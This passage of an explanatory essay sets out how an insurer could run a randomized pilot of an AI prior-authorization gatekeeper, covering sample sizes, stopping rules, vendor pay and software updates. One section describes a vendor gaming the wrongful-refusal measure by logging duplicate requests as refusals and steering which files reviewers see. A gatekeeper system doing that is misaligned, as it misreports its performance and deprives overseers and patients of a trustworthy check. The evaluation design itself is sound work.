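The insurer links the records of everyone who asked for a service, including those it refused, to hospital stays, prescriptions, deaths and claims paid by other insurers. It could then compare hospital stays in the two groups of clinics, but it would probably detect no difference.

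The vendor refuses 30% of requests and a tenth of those refusals are wrongful, so 3% of the patients who ask are wrongly denied. Suppose a wrongful denial raises a patient's risk of a hospital stay from 20% to 30%, a serious harm. Across everyone who asked, the rate rises by only 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 percentage points. Statisticians call this dilution, and it also limited the ambulance evaluation. Under the formula above, detecting a rise from 20.0% to 20.3% takes about 280,000 people per group.

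Assigning whole clinics raises the number further. Patients at the same clinic resemble each other, so a second patient from a clinic adds less information than a patient from a new one. Researchers multiply the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinic and ICC, the intracluster correlation, runs from 0 (patients at the same clinic are no more alike than patients at different clinics) to 1 (they are identical). Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies an ICC of about 0.006. If the insurer assumes an ICC of 0.01 and 150 patients per clinic, the design effect is 2.49. The insurer, which has 150 clinics, would then need about 700,000 people in each group, from about 4,700 clinics.

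Bigger clinics would hardly help. With 1,000 patients per clinic, the insurer would still need about 3,100 clinics per group, and it would need at least about 2,800 at any clinic size. Hemming and Taljaard note that adding clusters generally increases a trial's power more than enlarging them does.

The Kenyan trial had the same problem. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of its records found that clinicians with the tool were clearly more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues couldn't detect a difference in treatment failure among 9,347 patients. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000.

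An insurer can avoid much of this problem by concentrating on people whom the gatekeeper could have harmed. The difference to be detected is larger among them, and the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of that difference.

| Whom the insurer follows in each group | Share of them wrongly refused in the pilot clinics | Hospital stays, comparison and pilot | People needed per group, before the design effect |
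|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asked for a service | 3% | 20.0% and 20.3% | 280,000 |
| Everyone the vendor refused, or would have refused | 10% | 20% and 21% | 25,600 |
| Those among them whom reviewers find entitled | 100% | 20% and 30% | 290 |

The last row is feasible. To find 290 entitled patients, reviewers have to read about 2,900 refusals from each group. The pilot clinics will produce nearly 490 refusals a month. In the comparison clinics, the vendor has to decide about 9,700 files in shadow mode to produce 2,900 would-be refusals. With only about two entitled patients per clinic, the design effect almost disappears. The only planned difference between the two groups is that the comparison patients got the treatment.

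Reviewers' mistakes weaken the comparison. If a quarter of the patients they judge entitled were not actually entitled, and refusal did those patients no harm, the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5, and the insurer needs about 500 patients per group instead of 290.

There is also an ethical problem, because the insurer must reverse any wrongful denial that reviewers find, and it then can't observe what the refusal would have done. In this design, the insurer immediately corrects errors found in the monthly sample of 100, and reviewers read the other refusals after the year ends. Patients keep their normal right to resubmit and appeal throughout. An insurer that finds the wait unacceptable could have every refusal re-read immediately, for about $1.8 million a year at $300 a file. But the pilot would then test the gatekeeper together with a second check, which the insurer would have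 to keep when it expanded.

Hospital stays are also a poor measure of untreated back pain. If 40% of treated patients and 60% of wrongly refused ones were still in severe pain after three months, a phone survey could detect the difference with about 95 people per group. The callers would need to keep trying patients who don't answer. Korom and colleagues relied on the clinics' routine follow-up calls and got an answer for 38.5% of visits. Agweyu and colleagues called unreachable patients again every day and lost track of only 90 out of about 9,700. Their callers also didn't know which clinicians had used the tool.

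### People who stopped asking

Comparing patients who asked is safe only if the same kinds of patients ask in both groups. Hemming and Taljaard warn that when the people identifying participants already know the lottery's result, the bias is unpredictable and can reduce a trial to little more than an observational study. A doctor at a pilot clinic who decides that a request isn't worth the paperwork in effect removes a patient from the study.

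So before the lottery, the insurer lists every patient with chronic back pain at all 300 clinics. It then counts the services those patients receive, whether or not anyone made a request. This table shows a year's results per 10,000 listed patients, assuming that paperwork deters 200 requests.

| | Comparison clinics | Pilot clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Services that doctors order or request | 1,500 | 1,300 |
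| Refused | 0 | 390 |
| Delivered | 1,500 | 910 |
| Delivered and within the rules, according to reviewers | 1,095 | 910 |

An audit of delivered services shows that pilot clinics deliver 185 fewer proper services. Re-reading the refusals identifies 39 of these as wrongful denials. The other 146 are services that entitled patients never requested, so they left no file to re-read.

By the savings criterion, the pilot avoided 590 services, worth $2.36 million. About 31% of that money was owed to patients. With 150 clinics per group and an ICC of 0.01, the insurer has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 100 proper services per 10,000 patients, so it would very likely detect a loss of 185. Hemming and Taljaard point out that using measurements from before the lottery can make such comparisons considerably more precise. The insurer already has years of claims it could use for this.

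If the two groups of clinics differ in who asks, the comparison of 290 patients also becomes less reliable. Entitled patients who persist through the paperwork may be sicker than those who give up, which would make the refusals look more harmful than they are.

### Rules fixed in advance

The insurer publishes its rules for expanding, pausing and stopping before it sees any results. These are examples.

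| When | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| End of shadow mode | 45 or fewer of 400 refusals are wrongful | Go live in the clinics that the lottery chooses |
| | 46 to 74 are wrongful | Fix the system and repeat the test once |
| | 75 or more are wrongful | Stop |
| During the live year | 20 or more of the month's 100 re-read refusals are wrongful, or independent physicians link a death or serious injury to a refusal | Pause |
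| End of the live year | The upper confidence limit on the wrongful share is below 15%, proper care has fallen by less than 10%, and the correct denials alone save more than the system costs | Expand |
| | The lower confidence limit is above 15%, or the insurer has paused twice for the same cause | Stop |

During a pause, the insurer approves every request and the vendor goes back to shadow mode, so no patient loses a service because of the pause. If the results at the end of the year fit neither row, the pilot continues but does not expand.

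The upper confidence limit matters more than the estimate. If reviewers re-read 40 denials and find two wrongful, the estimate is 5%, but the true share could be as high as 17%. A rule based on the upper limit would give an insurer a reason to check more files, whereas one based on the estimate would reward it for checking very few. To keep the upper limit below 15%, the estimate must be about 11% or lower with 400 files, but it can be 13.7% with 2,900.

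The rules should also reliably fail bad systems. With 400 files, a vendor whose true wrongful share is 10% passes the shadow test about 82% of the time, compared with 17% of the time at a 13% share and about 2% at a 15% share. Repeats must be limited because a vendor at 15% that could try ten times would have about a 17% chance of passing at least once. The pause rule would wrongly interrupt a vendor at 10% in only about 2% of pilots. If a vendor's wrongful share rose to 25%, the rule would catch it within a month nine times out of ten.

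The 15% limit is near the 13% that federal auditors found in Medicare Advantage, and an insurer could reasonably set it much lower. The limit reflects how many people the insurer is willing to refuse wrongly to save money, so the insurer's board or an elected official should choose it, and the vendor should have no say. It should also depend on how much wrongful denials harm patients. If wrongly refused patients turn out to be hospitalized more often, the limit might drop to 5%.

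The imagined vendor would probably pass the shadow test but fail at the end of the year. Only 10% of its refusals are wrongful, but proper care fell by 17% because so many entitled patients never asked for it. An insurer that only re-read refusals would have missed this drop and expanded the program.

Agweyu and colleagues had an independent safety board that met after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. They set no formal rules for stopping based on results, partly because their tool only advised clinicians. A gatekeeper can leave a patient without treatment, so a pilot of one has more reason to set those rules in advance.

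If the insurer expands, it can turn the expansion into another test by randomly choosing the order in which the remaining clinics join, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. According to *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, this design is a valid choice when a phased introduction is inevitable, and gives better evidence than most non-randomized studies, provided that researchers allow for changes over time. *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* describes it as suited to policies that will go ahead whatever the result. It is therefore a poor choice for the pilot, because the insurer must be able to decide against expanding afterward.

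CMS extended its ambulance program in five waves and could have randomized their order. The analysis would need some care, though, because Hemming and Taljaard note that such stepped-wedge studies may assume that an effect appears immediately and lasts. WISeR's effect on back injections shrank by more than half in one quarter.

### How to pay the vendor

Under WISeR's formula, a vendor with a top quality score earns about $970 for refusing a $4,000 service. The imagined vendor would make 5,850 refusals in the live year and earn about $5.7 million. The insurer could pay it the same amount as a flat fee of $291 for each of the 19,500 requests, whatever the decision. The vendor would then have no financial reason to refuse a doubtful case, so the pay scheme wouldn't affect the refusals that the pilot measures.

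Tying the vendor's pay to a low share of wrongful refusals would corrupt the pilot's main measurement, because the vendor could lower the share without correcting any mistakes. If it made 390 refusals, 39 of them wrongful, and then logged 100 duplicate requests as refusals, the share would fall from 10% to 8%. The vendor would also have an incentive to influence which files reviewers saw and what was in them. For the same reason, the insurer should draw each month's sample only after the vendor has made its decisions.

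A vendor can earn a flat fee with hasty work, so the pause rule and the threat of losing the contract have to guard against that. The insurer must also keep the flat fee when it expands the program. If it later starts paying the vendor a share of averted spending, the vendor's incentives will differ from those in the pilot, and the insurer should repeat the re-review.

### When the software changes during the pilot

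The vendor will want to improve its AI product over the course of a year. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu argue in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (2025) that trials of frozen models are a poor fit for large language models, whose behavior also depends on prompts, screens and users. They would test the whole changing system and monitor it continuously. But they accept that for high-risk uses, or systems that act without a person, the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits. Refusing care is a high-risk use, and a gatekeeper that kept learning from its appeals would get the least information about patients who never appeal.

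A reasonable compromise is to allow changes on fixed dates under conditions written beforehand. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan for hospital prediction models. The hospital specifies which parts of the model may change and which results would trigger a return to the old version. It keeps every old version and tests each new one silently. In the paper's example, a sepsis model becomes inaccurate for patients over 70, so the hospital turns off its alerts for that group, corrects the model and runs it silently for seven days before using it again. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, likewise asks makers to describe planned changes, how they will test them and what effects they expect, in its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). That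 guidance covers medical devices, but an insurer could write the same terms into a vendor's contract.

Testing an update can take little reviewer time, because reviewers need to read only the cases that the old and new versions decide differently. If both versions decide the same 1,000 requests and disagree on 50, reviewers need to read only those 50.

| | Files | Proper requests | Improper requests |
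|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new version refuses | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Only the old version refuses | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Change in refusals under the new version | +10 | +7 | +3 |

The new version would save more money, but seven of its ten additional refusals would be wrongful. That would raise wrongful denials by almost a quarter, from about 30 per 1,000 requests to about 37. Reviewers would discover this by reading 50 files. If the insurer then allowed an update, it would record which version decided each case and report each version's results separately.

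Clinicians' decisions can also change over time, even when the software doesn't. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice dealt with how users adapt to it. The paper proposes introducing and withdrawing the advice at staggered, randomly chosen times. The insurer could hide the software's suggestions from a few of the vendor's clinicians all year and from a few others only after six months. If clinicians who lose the suggestions then make more wrongful denials than clinicians who never had them, relying on the software has probably weakened their judgment.

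The insurer should assign this by clinician, since a clinician's habits carry over from one case to the next. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) note that the judge in the Public Safety Assessment trial might have ignored the score to treat every defendant alike, so the trial can't establish what would happen if the judge saw the score in every case.

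### Cost, delay and unclear rules

At $300 per file, reading 800 files after shadow mode and 200 a month during the live year costs $960,000. The vendor's fee for its shadow decisions adds about $390,000. The total of $1.35 million is about 6% of the $23.4 million in services that the vendor would refuse in the pilot clinics that year. Measuring hospital stays among wrongly refused patients costs another $4.6 million, mostly for the vendor's shadow decisions in the comparison clinics. An insurer that can't afford that could measure pain instead, which needs a third as many patients.

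Delaying the gatekeeper at the comparison clinics costs more than the reviews, because those clinics go on billing for about $24 million of improper services in a year. But if all 300 clinics had joined at once, about 2,800 more patients would have lost treatment they were entitled to. The whole design takes about 18 months, including three for the final reading. WISeR is due to run for six years, so CMS would have had time for it.

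Unclear coverage rules are a harder problem. If the rule says a patient must have tried "conservative treatment" first, one reviewer may accept six weeks of exercise at home and another may insist on a physical therapist. Reviewers should be able to mark a file as unclear, and the insurer should report the wrongful share with and without such files. If 36 of the 400 refusals in the shadow test are clearly wrongful and another 16 are unclear, the share is 9% if only the clear ones count and 13% if both do. The vendor would fail if the expansion rules were applied to the higher figure, since 52 is more than 45. The insurer can then settle what "conservative treatment" means and test again, before any patient is refused an injection because the rule was unclear.
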